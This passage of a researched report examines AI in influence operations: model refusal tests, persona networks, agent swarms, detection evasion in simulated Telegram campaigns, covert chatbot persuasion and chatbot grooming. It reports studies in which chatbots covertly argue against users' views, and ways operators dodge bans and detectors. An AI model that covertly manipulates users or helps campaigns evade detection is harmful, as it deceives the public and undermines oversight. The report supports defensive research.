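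| Nothing on the subject | 24.4% |
| The original propaganda | 47.4% |
| GPT-3's articles | 43.5% |
| GPT-3's articles, without two that missed the point | 45.6% |
| GPT-3's articles, written from improved instructions | 46.4% |
| The best of those articles on each subject | 52.7% |

The last figure probably overstates GPT-3's performance. The researchers used the survey's own results to pick the best article on each subject, so some of those articles may have done well by luck. A propagandist would have to choose articles before seeing how readers reacted.

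The experiment is now mainly of historical interest because GPT-3 was far weaker than current models, which would probably do at least as well. Even with a newer model, the experiment would be limited because participants read a whole article as part of a survey and gave their opinions immediately afterwards. Matching the original propaganda is also a modest achievement, since only 38.7% of readers found that propaganda trustworthy. AI-written posts that were only as persuasive as the Russian tweets of 2016 might have no more measurable effect than those tweets did.

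### Cost, and whether models refuse

*Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* (Williams, Burke-Moore and colleagues, 2025) compared the price of human and AI writing. One Chinese content service charged about $15 for an article of 500 to 800 words, so ten articles a day would cost about $4,500 a month. The same volume cost about 30 cents with Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro, or $9 with Meta's Llama 3 on a rented computer.

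That makes the writing about 15,000 times cheaper, but an operation also has to pay for accounts, servers, advertising and people to manage them. Saving $4,500 a month would hardly have mattered to a large, well-funded organisation such as the Internet Research Agency. It matters much more to a very small operation, such as the pro-Ukrainian network that Meta traced to Bulgaria, although cheap articles didn't bring that network many followers.

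Williams and colleagues also tested whether models would refuse to help. They gave 13 models, released between 2019 and April 2024, 2,200 requests for parts of a British disinformation campaign. The parts included false reports that the voting date had changed, false accusations against real members of Parliament, biographies for fake accounts, posts and replies. The researchers used no tricks to get around the models' safety training, yet only three models (Llama 2, Gemma and Gemini 1.0 Pro) explicitly refused more than 10% of the requests in any category.

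Refusing the right requests is difficult. Llama 2 and Gemma also rejected some harmless questions about elections, and all three models refused more often when asked to write as a right-wing person than as a left-wing one. Many of the requests would look innocent on their own, such as a request to write a Twitter biography for a left-wing resident of a particular town. The researchers don't argue that models should refuse all of them.

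In one study, 2,340 people in Britain tried to tell text written by 13 language models from text written by humans. They mistook text from nine of the models for human writing more than half the time. They mistook Llama 3's text for human writing 62% of the time, which was more often than they correctly identified text that humans had written. Text about a false voting date in London was less convincing than text about members of Parliament.

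These models are all out of date, so their refusal rates are a poor guide to how companies' products behave now. A refusal also doesn't necessarily stop a campaign, as with the Chinese effort against Japan's Sanae Takaichi. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) points out that operators may use different companies' models at different stages of a campaign. Anyone can download an open model and run it privately, so an operator refused by one company may just switch to another model.

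### The International Burke Institute

Generating profile photos was the first common use of AI in influence operations. Meta now regularly finds synthetic personas, invented people whose photos, videos and writing all come from AI. Its clearest example is a Russian network that promoted the International Burke Institute, a supposed "expert community" in Israel.

The personas posed as analysts, investigative journalists and former government employees. Each had an AI-generated profile photo and spoke to the camera in Instagram videos. Keeping the same invented face from one video to the next would once have taken a lot of manual work.

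OpenAI was the first to discover the operation, when it found ChatGPT accounts that very likely belonged to people in Russia. The users wrote their instructions in Russian, asked mostly for posts in English, and told ChatGPT to remove any sign of their native language. They published the posts under the institute's name and through apparently ordinary accounts. The institute's account also replied to real writers on Substack, a newsletter platform, usually inviting them to follow the account.

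Much of the deception didn't depend on AI. OpenAI checked 36 articles linked to the institute's supposed experts and found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere. A migration study co-written by Kate Hooper appeared under the name and photograph of Kate Howell, an Australian professor of food science. The website also listed at least three current or former experts from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. None of them had heard of it, according to Brandt's *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*. A "sovereignty index" presented Russia favourably and Western countries as dependent on others.

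The parts that ChatGPT didn't write contained some revealing mistakes. An article on the website called Germany's "traffic-light coalition" the "Svetofor coalition", using the word for "traffic light" in Russian and several other Slavic languages. A Telegram channel posing as an American outlet offered "a totally unhackneyed perspective on hazzy". ChatGPT could remove such errors from the posts, but using it also exposed the operators, because OpenAI could see their instructions.

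The institute denies being part of a foreign information operation. In a statement quoted by The Jerusalem Post, it says that it operates in Israel, publishes original research and gives full credit to its sources. That last claim is hard to reconcile with the migration study. Brandt notes that the institute also didn't address UNICEF's statement that the two were not partners, contrary to what the website claimed. OpenAI found signs that a few real people in Israel may have represented the institute at conferences and in article submissions, but couldn't establish how they were connected to the operators in Russia.

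The personas attracted few people on Meta's services, where the network had about 200 followers on Facebook and 200 on Instagram after spending about $6,400 on advertising. That is at least $16 per follower, compared with about 12 cents for the freelancers who bought patriotic advertisements in France and Africa. The operators' Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each, but many weren't mainly about the institute.

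### Has AI brought operations a larger audience?

In May 2024 Ben Nimmo, who devised the Breakout Scale and was by then at OpenAI, said in remarks published by LAist that AI helped operators with volume and translation but not with distribution. They still had to reach people in a way that seemed credible, he said. AI can help a little with distribution, as when the Israeli influence-for-hire network automated comments to promote its posts. But most of the operations OpenAI has exposed since then have had small audiences.

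The main exceptions are two operations that OpenAI exposed in October 2026. In one, Russian operators posed as a regional education authority in Peru and persuaded some schools to hold activities about Ukraine. The activities featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. According to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), a Polish news report about one school's event then led a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament to suggest an entry ban on Bandera's supporters.

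Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that OpenAI placed the Russian operation in Category Five of the Breakout Scale, the first it had disrupted at that level. AI had little to do with the operation's success. The operators used ChatGPT mainly for internal reports, and in some of these they took credit for events they hadn't caused. The Peruvian deception relied on a fake email address that schools trusted.

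The same operators ran a sham research centre that hired people in Latin America. These employees apparently didn't know they were working for Russians, and they produced much of the centre's published research themselves (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*). The Internet Research Agency recruited unwitting Americans in much the same way before generative AI existed.

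AI mattered more to the second operation, which was Iranian and probably commercial. Its operators invented seven authors, used ChatGPT to pitch and polish long articles, and published almost 100 of them in small outlets around the world. Middle East Monitor, a website based in Britain, published at least 21 articles under four of the invented names. Darren Linvill of Clemson University told NPR that an Iranian operation would have struggled to write so convincingly a few years ago.

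This is the best recent evidence that AI can help an operation get past editors. But it is only one case, and some of the outlets were easy to get into. Daily Kos, an American progressive site, published one of the personas, but anyone can post in its community section without prior staff review.

### Has AI transformed these campaigns?

Some officials describe a major change. Kaja Kallas, the European Union's foreign policy chief, says the use of AI in incidents recorded by the EEAS has "increased exponentially". Senator Mark Warner said AI tools could help foreign operators plan their work and choose audiences, which he called "a significant evolution in the threat". Drozdiak (2026), in *Russia, China and Iran Harness AI for US Midterm Disinformation*, quotes him but reports that it was unclear whether anyone was using AI to plan campaigns against the midterms.

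Brandt, a former director of the US intelligence office responsible for foreign influence, describes AI as "accelerating, if not wholly revolutionizing" these operations. That description fits the evidence. AI has greatly changed how operators produce content, but they still depend on finding an audience, and their most successful recent methods include deceiving schools and paying influencers.

Meta argues that its defences still work, because it found the networks in its report through their behaviour and technical traces, which AI can't easily disguise. This argument is partly circular, since any network that hid its behaviour successfully would be missing from the report. The TikTok study by Luceri and colleagues gives Meta some independent support, because it found that most traditional signals still worked. But Meta has an interest in saying that AI-enabled operations are under control,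 since it develops AI models and has to defend its record on removing fake accounts.

OpenAI has similar interests. Reports of small audiences make its product look less dangerous, and reports of foreign operators it has caught make the company look vigilant. It did publish the Peruvian case, which reached a European politician, and that is some evidence that it doesn't report only failed operations. The larger problem is that OpenAI learns about operators from their use of ChatGPT. It would have no instructions to read from a more careful group that ran an open model on its own computers.

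## What could AI agents and chatbots change next?

AI may soon let an operator run thousands of personas with hardly any staff, argue with people one at a time, or plant stories that chatbots repeat. Warnings about swarms of AI agents rest mostly on argument and simulation. In experiments, chatbots change people's opinions in conversation, but an operator would first have to get people to talk to one. Chatbots already sometimes cite Russian propaganda sites, and researchers disagree about whether deliberate manipulation explains it.

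### Swarms of AI agents

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision. Schroeder, Cha and 20 colleagues gave the best-known warning about using agents for propaganda in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (*Science*, 2026). They argue that one operator could run thousands of AI personas as a swarm. The agents would keep lasting identities and memories, pursue shared goals while varying their wording, adapt to reactions in real time, and work across platforms with little human oversight.

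The argument is that a swarm of AI agents could overcome the limits of operations run by human staff, such as Russia's Internet Research Agency. A swarm could post around the clock, identify communities, join them using their own slang and test many versions of a message. Its accounts would also lack the repeated wording and timing that expose many networks.

Schroeder and colleagues worry most about false agreement. People judge an opinion partly by how many others seem to hold it, but a crowd's judgement is informative only if its members form their views independently. Personas spread across communities that otherwise have little in common could make a fringe view look widely shared. The researchers also expect swarms to harass critics, adjusting to each reply until the target withdraws from public life. Chinese police operators already try to do this by hand.

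Agents are capable enough for much of this work. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) cites figures from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. In November 2025, the best model could complete software tasks that take professionals almost five hours, with a 50% success rate, and the length of tasks that models could complete at that rate had been doubling about every seven months. The best agents now often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

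Swarms would still need to find readers, and the claim that they would quickly improve themselves depends on having them. If 2.0% of readers share one version of a post and 2.2% share another, a swarm would need about 80,000 views of each to reliably tell them apart. Most tweets from the Chinese and Iranian networks that Twitter removed in 2022 got no likes, so an agent running those accounts would have had almost nothing to learn from. A swarm that had already built an audience could learn much faster.

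Schroeder and colleagues present most of these harms as possibilities that depend on how platforms respond. Known operations have used some of the techniques they describe. The Israeli influence-for-hire network automated its comments but still employed people. In the cases OpenAI exposed in 2026, people typed instructions into ChatGPT and used the results. Public cases may not be typical, though, because a swarm that worked as described would be hard to recognise.

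### What simulated campaigns can show

Releasing a swarm of AI agents on a real platform would be unethical, so researchers have built artificial platforms. In *IO Factory*, Olejnik, Dong and colleagues (2026) simulated a social network in which a language model played all 10,000 citizens. They ran each simulation twice, once without a campaign and once with 1,000 AI operators guided by an AI manager, and repeated the pair 13 times for each of two campaigns.

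The campaigns moved the simulated citizens' beliefs in the intended direction. On a scale from 0 to 10, trust in Russia and support for eating insects each rose by about 0.13 more than without the operators. In the other campaign, trust in public institutions fell by an extra 0.34. The citizens posted about Russia roughly three times as often as about eating insects, though the two beliefs moved by the same amount.

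These numbers follow partly from the simulation's own rules. An AI model judged each post a citizen encountered, and a formula then adjusted that citizen's belief:

change = persuasiveness × trust in the source × repetition × direction × three further weights

The formula assumes that reading a persuasive post changes what people believe, so the results can't be evidence that it does. The simulation also had one operator for every ten citizens, a ratio that would require a million accounts for a campaign on a platform with 10 million users. Olejnik and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the *Science* paper, say their results don't estimate real-world persuasion. They offer the system as a way to make assumptions explicit and trace how a campaign's posts spread.

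In *TeleTwin*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) compared simulated channels on Telegram, a messaging app, with real ones. They collected 1.07 million messages from 195 public channels and used a language model to imitate 100 of the channels. They gave the model each channel's posts from March to May 2025 and had it simulate June to August, which included the war between Iran and Israel.

The simulated channels received no direct notice that a war had begun, but they reacted to real posts from official and state media that were fed into the simulation. Their daily volume of posts about the conflict correlated with the real figures at 0.86, compared with 0.64 for a simpler statistical model. But on the first day of the war, real volume was 10.6 times that of a typical day the week before, while simulated volume was only 2.2 times as high. About 52% of simulated messages were about the conflict,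 compared with 27% of real ones. The simulated channels also forwarded the same items too often.

#### Hiding a campaign among real posts

The researchers also tested whether standard detection methods could find AI-written campaigns. They invented harmless stories about fictitious organisations, built campaigns around them and added these to their copy of the real Telegram data, without posting anything online. A search for identical text found every copy-and-paste campaign but did no better than chance once each channel reworded the message. Searches for shared links or simultaneous posting also failed when the campaign dropped the links or spread out its posts.

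Comparing the meaning of posts worked much better. It identified campaigns in which each channel pushed the story four times a day, even when half the channels wrote in Russian and half in English. At one post a day it was no longer useful, because at most one of the ten most suspicious channels belonged to the campaign. A threshold low enough to catch 80% of the quietest campaign's channels also flagged about 17% of innocent ones. It wrongly flagged 27% of channels aligned with Iran, 2% of Palestinian and Arab channels, and none of the Israeli channels, though there were only eight of those.

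When the researchers ran campaigns inside the simulation instead, every detection method failed. The campaigns didn't stand out because the simulated channels all reacted to the same news in the style of the same model. By the researchers' measure, these channels' posts resembled one another about 40 times as much as real channels' posts did.

Simulated publics are generally hard to trust because copies of one language model tend to notice the same things and respond alike. Real people have different histories, habits and interests, and many ignore politics, so a simulation could overstate how readily a story spreads. If more people write their posts with AI, real discussion may grow more uniform. That could make simulations more realistic, but it may also make campaigns harder to find.

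### Persuasion in conversation

In the largest study of persuasion through conversation with AI, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models, for nine minutes on average. Under average conditions, people moved 9.4 points towards the model's position on a 100-point scale of agreement. The researchers estimate that the most persuasive combination of methods would move them 15.9 points.

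A conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the conversation's effect remained. Tailoring the arguments to each person, which many people fear most, added less than half a point on average.

The best predictor of persuasion was the number of checkable claims a model made. Instructing models to focus on facts and evidence raised the effect from 8.3 to 10.6 points but made some models less accurate. In one version of GPT-4o, the share of accurate claims was 62% with this instruction, compared with 78% with other instructions. The false claims don't seem to have caused the increase in persuasion. When the researchers told a model to make things up, it became less accurate and no more persuasive. An operator could therefore persuade people effectively with true claims, and AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively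 sway voters in either direction* (2026) notes that accurate arguments can still mislead by omission.

Opinions of well-known candidates moved less. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues ran experiments around elections in the United States, Canada and Poland for *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025). Among about 2,300 Americans, a chatbot moved support for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris by a couple of points out of 100. David Rand, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that this was substantially more than campaign advertisements usually achieve. The effects were larger in Canada and Poland. Roughly a third of the effect lasted more than a month, according to a published summary of the study. In all three countries, models arguing for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims.

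Chen and colleagues compared chatbots with a real campaign video in an August 2025 survey of 12,988 Americans. The chatbots raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower in-state rate of college tuition by 20 percentage points, and the video raised it by 14. Part of the difference may be due to time, because the video ran for a minute at most, while a typical conversation had seven turns. Every model argued the position the researchers gave it.

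Persuading people to act may be a separate skill from changing their opinions. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions after a conversation. A persuasive chatbot raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other. The methods that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures, and the effect on signing was concentrated among people who already supported the cause. An influence operation could therefore mobilise sympathisers without changing anyone's mind, as the Internet Research Agency attempted when it invited them to rallies.

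### Who would talk to an operator's chatbot?

All these experiments used paid participants. An operator would have to find its own audience, and could do so by controlling a chatbot that people already use. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and other unrelated subjects. Users noticed at once, but they might miss a subtler change.

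In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested whether a chatbot could covertly change its users' political views over several weeks. They built a general-purpose chatbot, and 3,160 American voters used it for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot quietly argued against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted the conversation. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

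| Measure | Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | One open conversation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shift in opinion, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift on supporting a $1,500 monthly payment, in percentage points | 1 | 21 |

Hidden persuasion mostly failed because the chatbot had few opportunities to attempt it. The chatbot brought up basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and four in ten users never saw it mentioned, even after the researchers added features that encouraged people to discuss the economy. The mentions were also short. Among people who received the arguments, the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations. Users in this group were slightly more likely to find the chatbot biased and slightly less willing to recommend it.

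The comparison favors the open conversation because the researchers measured its effect immediately. If about 40% of that effect lasted a month, as in the British experiments, it would shrink to roughly 0.14 standard deviations, still about four times the hidden effect. However, Velez and colleagues changed only the chatbot's instructions. A company that also trained its model to persuade might have a larger effect, and one acting under a government's orders might not care about losing some users.

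Political conversations with chatbots are rare. Velez and colleagues cite an analysis by Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. It found that about 0.5% of American conversations in the last week of September 2026, shortly before the midterms, were about elections or voting.

An operator could instead have AI personas start conversations with strangers on social media. Suppose they approach 100,000 people and 1% stay for a proper discussion. If 20% of those 1,000 change sides, as on the tuition question, that makes 200 people, of whom perhaps 80 would still hold the new view a month later. The 1% is a guess, and the total depends heavily on it. On these numbers, the operator's main difficulty is getting people to stay in the conversation. Suspicion would make this harder, since people who think a chatbot is politically biased find it less convincing, according to *Perceived political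 bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (2026).

### Chatbot grooming

It may be easier to influence the answers of chatbots that people already trust. Chatbot grooming means filling the web with propaganda so that chatbots learn or cite it. The propaganda could enter a model's training data, where it might affect answers long afterwards, or a chatbot could find it while searching the web for an answer.

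The main suspect is the Pravda network, a group of websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reported that it had 150 sites. The American Sunlight Project, a research group, counted 182 domains and about 3.6 million articles a year, according to McKenzie Sadeghi, who studied the network at NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources. Pulse Z reports that the network later published as many as 23,000 articles a day.

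Few people seem to read the network's sites. The Decoder reports that one had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) reports NewsGuard's conclusion that the network's real audience is chatbots. That is plausible, but low readership is weak evidence that the network is meant for chatbots, since many influence operations have few readers.

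Three audits in 2025 produced very different figures, largely because they asked different questions.

| Audit | What it asked | What it tested | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NewsGuard, March | Do chatbots repeat false stories that the network has spread? | 10 chatbots, 15 stories | About a third of responses repeated them |
| *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, April | Do chatbots support such stories or cite the network, and does a lack of reliable sources explain it? | 4 chatbots, 416 responses | 5% supported a false claim, and 8% cited the network |
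| Maristany de las Casas, October | How often do chatbots cite any source attributed to the Russian state? | 4 chatbots, 300 responses | 18% cited one, but only two links led to the Pravda network |

The April audit, published in Harvard's *Misinformation Review*, attributes the problem to "data voids", subjects on which reliable sources have published little or nothing. Almost all of the 34 responses that cited the network answered very specific questions, such as ones about supposed biological laboratories in Armenia. Only four used the citation to support a false claim. The researchers also criticise NewsGuard for not publishing all its questions and for counting some answers that mentioned a claim only to flag it as disinformation.

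Data voids and grooming are compatible explanations. Someone who publishes thousands of articles on a subject that nobody else covers is exploiting a void, and may also have created the subject. Stories can fill a void without anyone targeting chatbots. Lawfare describes how Storm-1516's invented scandals spread through so many fringe outlets that they eventually appear in search results. The audit still gives good reason to doubt that the network has changed chatbots' answers to ordinary questions about the war.

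Maristany de las Casas (2025) found in *Talking points*, an investigation for the think tank Institute for Strategic Dialogue, that chatbots cited Russian state-attributed sources in 11% of answers to neutral questions and 24% of answers to questions that demanded evidence for a pro-Russian view. A chatbot can cite a source without endorsing it, but readers may assume the source is reliable when it appears beside Reuters or the United Nations.

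None of the audits used a representative sample of the questions people ask, so none shows how often an ordinary user would see the propaganda. They also can't distinguish propaganda a chatbot learned in training from propaganda it found through web search. Researchers could partly separate the two by asking the same questions with search switched off, and by testing models from before and after the network began covering a subject. The chatbots tested in the audits are now out of date.

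### What downloadable models mean for safeguards

An AI company's bans cannot stop operators who download a model and run it themselves, and nobody can recall a model that people have already copied.

Downloadable models are good enough for much of this work. In experiments with 4,829 people, messages written by openly available models shifted opinions on subjects such as a carbon tax and an assault weapons ban (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, 2025). The simulated campaigns in *IO Factory* and *TeleTwin* also ran on downloadable models, and *TeleTwin* needed only one graphics processor.

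In the 2025 British study, a model small enough to run on a laptop shifted people's views by about 6 points. Extra optimisation for persuasion raised this to about 9, matching a 2024 version of GPT-4o. That result is slightly less alarming given that the small model's replies were chosen by a version of GPT-4o trained on more than 56,000 conversations with paid participants. But using ten times as much computing power to train a model added only about 1.6 points, so operators lose little persuasive power by using a smaller model than the leading companies offer.

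Chen and colleagues' experiment shows that refusals were never much of a barrier to generating political arguments. The loss of evidence would matter more, because AI companies would have no record of instructions like those that helped OpenAI trace the posts about American data centres. The operators would still need accounts, internet connections and some way to reach people, all of which leave traces elsewhere.

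## What do platforms and AI companies do about it?

Platforms remove networks of fake accounts, and AI companies ban people who use their models to write for such networks. This raises operators' costs and probably keeps some campaigns small, but rarely stops them for good. Russia's Doppelganger campaign and China's Spamouflage have both survived years of removals. Outsiders can't easily judge the companies' work because most of the evidence comes from the companies themselves.

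### From a tip to a takedown

The case of the International Burke Institute, the sham research centre promoted from Russia, began with an OpenAI investigation into social media posts written with ChatGPT. Investigators could read the operators' instructions to ChatGPT, and they found the resulting posts on X, LinkedIn, Facebook, Substack and Telegram. OpenAI banned the ChatGPT accounts and shared information with Meta, which used it to find the rest of the network on its own services.

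Neither Meta nor OpenAI could have seen the whole operation alone. Meta removed 7 Facebook accounts, 9 Pages and 8 Instagram accounts. It saw from its records that the operators had paid for advertisements in dollars, euros and Guatemalan quetzales, and it also found that they had uploaded fake papers by invented authors to real academic hosting sites. OpenAI had seen the operators use ChatGPT mainly for promotional posts, so they probably made the institute's videos of invented experts with another company's software.

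Both companies published their findings in August 2026. Meta also posts technical indicators, such as the web addresses a network used, on the code-sharing site GitHub, where other companies can check them against their own data. It then uses software and human investigators to watch for the same operators returning, and removes any new accounts it can connect to them. This is how it removed several groups of accounts linked to Russia's Social Design Agency in 2026.

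Neither company controlled the institute's website, which had listed Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky among its experts. The site was still online after the ban, according to Fortune (2026).

Platforms and AI companies also act on leads from each other and from outside researchers. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2024) describes an investigation of Russian ChatGPT users that began with indicators Meta had published. In May 2026 Google blocked two Hungarian-language domains from its news services after a lead from Meta. It also blocked 17 pro-Russian domains in Bulgarian and Romanian after leads from the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab.

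### Removing behaviour, not opinions

Meta removes foreign influence networks because they deceive people about who is speaking. A rule against pro-Russian opinions would silence people who sincerely hold them. It could also miss operations like ANO Dialog's, which promoted authentic Reuters articles.

The rule applies whichever side a network supports. In the same report as the Russian cases, Meta described removing the network that a Ukrainian in Bulgaria had built to support Ukraine. Meta says it has removed hundreds of networks in total. Russia, Iran and China together account for 108 of them, or about half at most.

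Platforms that judge accounts by their behaviour can still suspend legitimate ones by mistake, and restoring an account doesn't make up for lost campaign time. Days before the November 2026 midterms, X temporarily suspended the campaign account of Dan Sullivan, a Republican senator from Alaska, after flagging it as inauthentic, according to News Facts Network's *Dan Sullivan’s X Account Flagged as Inauthentic Days Before Alaska Senate Vote* (2026). In Florida, the Senate candidate Angie Nixon said Meta had temporarily suspended her Spanish-language Instagram account (IBTimes UK's *Meta Faces Election Interference Questions After Angie Nixon's Latino Instagram Is Suspended* (2026)).

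### What the companies publish

The companies' reports differ so much that their totals can't be compared.

| Company | What it usually publishes | What is usually missing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Meta | Accounts removed, followers, advertising, targets and country of origin | How many people saw the posts |
| Google | Channels removed, language and political slant, in quarterly bulletins | Audience, methods and often the country |
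| TikTok | Accounts, followers, targets and country of origin | The posts themselves |
| X | Occasional totals | Audience, posts and often the country |
| OpenAI | Detailed accounts of selected cases, often with a Breakout Scale rating | How many cases it leaves out |

Follower counts can be a misleading measure of reach on TikTok, which often recommends videos from accounts the viewer doesn't follow. Bond reported that in 2024 the research company Graphika found a Spamouflage account there with a video that had reached 1.5 million views before its removal. That reach was exceptional for Spamouflage, and the account's follower count might not have revealed it.

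### X's withdrawal from information sharing

Twitter used to let outsiders examine the networks it removed. On 26 October 2022, the day before Elon Musk bought the company, it gave researchers data on six Chinese and Iranian networks. DiResta writes that the Stanford Internet Observatory, where she worked, published more than 70 analyses of takedowns and influence operations between 2019 and 2024.

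By early 2024, X had largely withdrawn from the industry's system for sharing information about such networks, according to a Washington Post report that DiResta cites. Her group then found dozens of accounts on X, including 81 linked to China, that Meta had already identified in findings anyone could have used to look for them.

X still removes foreign networks. OpenAI found that X had independently suspended a group of accounts connected to "Tech and Tariffs", the Chinese campaign about American trade policy. In October 2026 X announced that it had suspended 13,000 accounts allegedly linked to Iran, China and Russia, but didn't give a figure for each country (Sunil (2026), in *X suspends 13,000 accounts linked to alleged foreign influence operations*).

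X's August announcement about 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts left out even more. X didn't give the size of the audience or say whether the 200 accounts discussing data centres and energy were a dedicated campaign or a small part of a spam operation. DiResta notes that X only implied it had removed the accounts, and that the announcement came nearly three months after OpenAI's report.

#### Showing where accounts are based

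In November 2025, X began showing the country where an account appears to be based. Users soon found popular accounts that posed as American political supporters but seemed to be run from other continents. Readers can now see some of the evidence that only the platform used to have.

Operators can hide their location with a proxy or a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a connection appear to come from somewhere else. X can warn that an account may be using one, but many ordinary people use them too. X had put this warning on the account that first posted Storm-1516's accusations against a Texas Senate candidate, but most viewers probably saw the story through larger accounts. A location label also can't show that a foreign government is paying an American influencer.

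### What AI companies can see

A platform sees a finished post and the account that published it, while an AI company can see the operator's instructions, the language they were written in, rejected drafts and requests to hide signs that the writer is foreign. It may also see the operators' reports to their managers. One such report, from the Chinese team behind the data-centre posts, explained how to keep Facebook from noticing that the team's accounts were coordinated.

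An AI company can't see what operators do with other software. It has to search public platforms to find out whether they posted the text its model generated and whether anyone read it.

Banning an operator's account stops the work done on it, but usually doesn't end the campaign. OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT in Russia or China, but operators there reached it through VPNs and could try again after a ban. OpenAI also says China's "cyber special operations" emphasise locally run Chinese models, which its bans can't affect.

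A ban also stops the company from observing the operator. After ChatGPT refused to help with a campaign against Japan's Sanae Takaichi, the Chinese user came back, which is how OpenAI learned that the campaign had gone ahead. An immediate ban would probably have prevented OpenAI from getting that evidence. But waiting gives an operator more time to use the model, so investigators have to decide when they have learned enough.

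AI companies can also try to keep propaganda out of their training data. Meta says it excludes material from known influence operations. This could reduce chatbot grooming through training, but a chatbot could still find the same propaganda in a web search.

### Do takedowns last?

The Chinese network on YouTube keeps coming back. Google removed 1,763 of its channels in April 2026 and another 5,090 in May. Google doesn't say how many were replacements and how many were older channels it had just found, so the increase could reflect better detection as well as more activity.

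The pattern on X is similar. *X Uncovers 200,000 Chinese Bot Accounts as State-Linked Influence Networks Persist* (Zhang, 2026) reports that in August 2019 Twitter disclosed 936 accounts behind a Chinese campaign against Hong Kong's protesters, plus a spam network of about 200,000 accounts. Seven years later X announced a suspected Chinese network that was also about 200,000 accounts. In January 2026 Nikita Bier, then X's head of product, said the Chinese government had a pool of 5 to 10 million accounts, registered before he tightened the sign-up process. If he was right, removing 200,000 of them would make little difference.

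In October 2026 Graphika found an account on X that seemed to have replaced a Spamouflage account removed earlier. It also found a supposed Philippine culture blog with more than 200,000 followers that now posted pro-China material and divisive content about the United States (ABC News' *Graphika finds China-linked Spamouflage accounts posing as US voters on X* (2026)). Graphika couldn't tell whether someone had hijacked the blog or bought it, but either would be a quick way to replace a lost audience.

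Accounts are also easy to stockpile. Meta found about 575,000 mostly dormant accounts mass-produced in Pakistan, probably for use once they were old enough to look established. Meta reported them in its work on fraud, but influence operators buy accounts from similar suppliers.

Removing an account doesn't necessarily remove what it posted. Just before the 2024 American election, X suspended some accounts that researchers and officials had linked to Russia. Two of the three videos the accounts had spread were already circulating widely, and other accounts still hosted them (WWNO's *X takes down accounts associated with Russian influence operation group* (2024)).

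#### Doppelganger's smaller campaigns

Meta acknowledges that disruption "displaces threats; it rarely eliminates them". The company says years of pressure led the contractors behind Doppelganger to add several smaller campaigns to their one huge one. This is plausible, since Facebook's defences gave them good reason to try something else. But they may also have diversified to win more work from the Kremlin, so the smaller campaigns don't prove that the removals worked.

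There is better evidence that Meta limited Doppelganger's audience. The campaign mostly gave up linking to copied news sites on Facebook. But Meta doesn't publish the figures outsiders would need to check how many people saw the ads that replaced those links.

#### What a takedown costs the operator

A takedown does the most damage when the accounts are hard to replace. The Iranian network aimed at the United States had built a large following on a few Instagram accounts, which would take time to rebuild. A Spamouflage account that nobody follows is very easy to replace. The Chinese-language spam accounts on Japanese X were short-lived, which suggests that spammers can tolerate losing accounts quickly.

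Exposure may also matter more to a government that has to answer for its actions. After the 2022 takedowns of covert pro-American accounts, the Pentagon reportedly reviewed its practices, and Lawfare describes a move from fake personas towards paid advertising. The campaigns continued, but one of their more deceptive methods changed.

Some operations depend little on social media. In the Russian and Iranian campaigns that OpenAI exposed in October 2026, the company found that stories planted in established news outlets seemed to reach more people than fake accounts did, according to NPR. Banning the operators does not remove the articles already published.

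A proper test would compare networks that a platform removed with similar ones that it left alone. Platforms would be reluctant to leave a known Russian network running for an experiment. But when Meta removes a network and X doesn't, researchers could track its accounts on X to see how large an audience they gain. The comparison would be imperfect because the two platforms have different users, and it would require data that X no longer gives researchers freely.

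### Labels and provenance marks

Platforms also label some AI-generated images and videos. One way to identify them is Content Credentials, an open standard backed by companies including Adobe, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. A camera or AI tool attaches a record of how it made the file and signs it cryptographically. If someone changes the file, the signature no longer matches. A platform can read a valid record and show a label.

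The record is easy to lose, since screenshots don't copy it and many websites strip it from uploads. Watermarks such as Google's SynthID are harder to remove because they make tiny changes to the image itself. But operators can choose tools that don't add a watermark, so a picture without one isn't necessarily real. If platforms label only some AI-made images, people may trust the unlabelled ones more than they should.

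An AI label also doesn't show whether a claim is true or who is making it. An honest campaigner's leaflet would need a label if it had AI illustrations, while an ordinary video of a hired actor lying would not. If "Ani", the invented young woman who promoted a party to Armenians abroad, had been labelled, viewers would have known that she was artificial but not that she was promoting the party for a Russian organisation.

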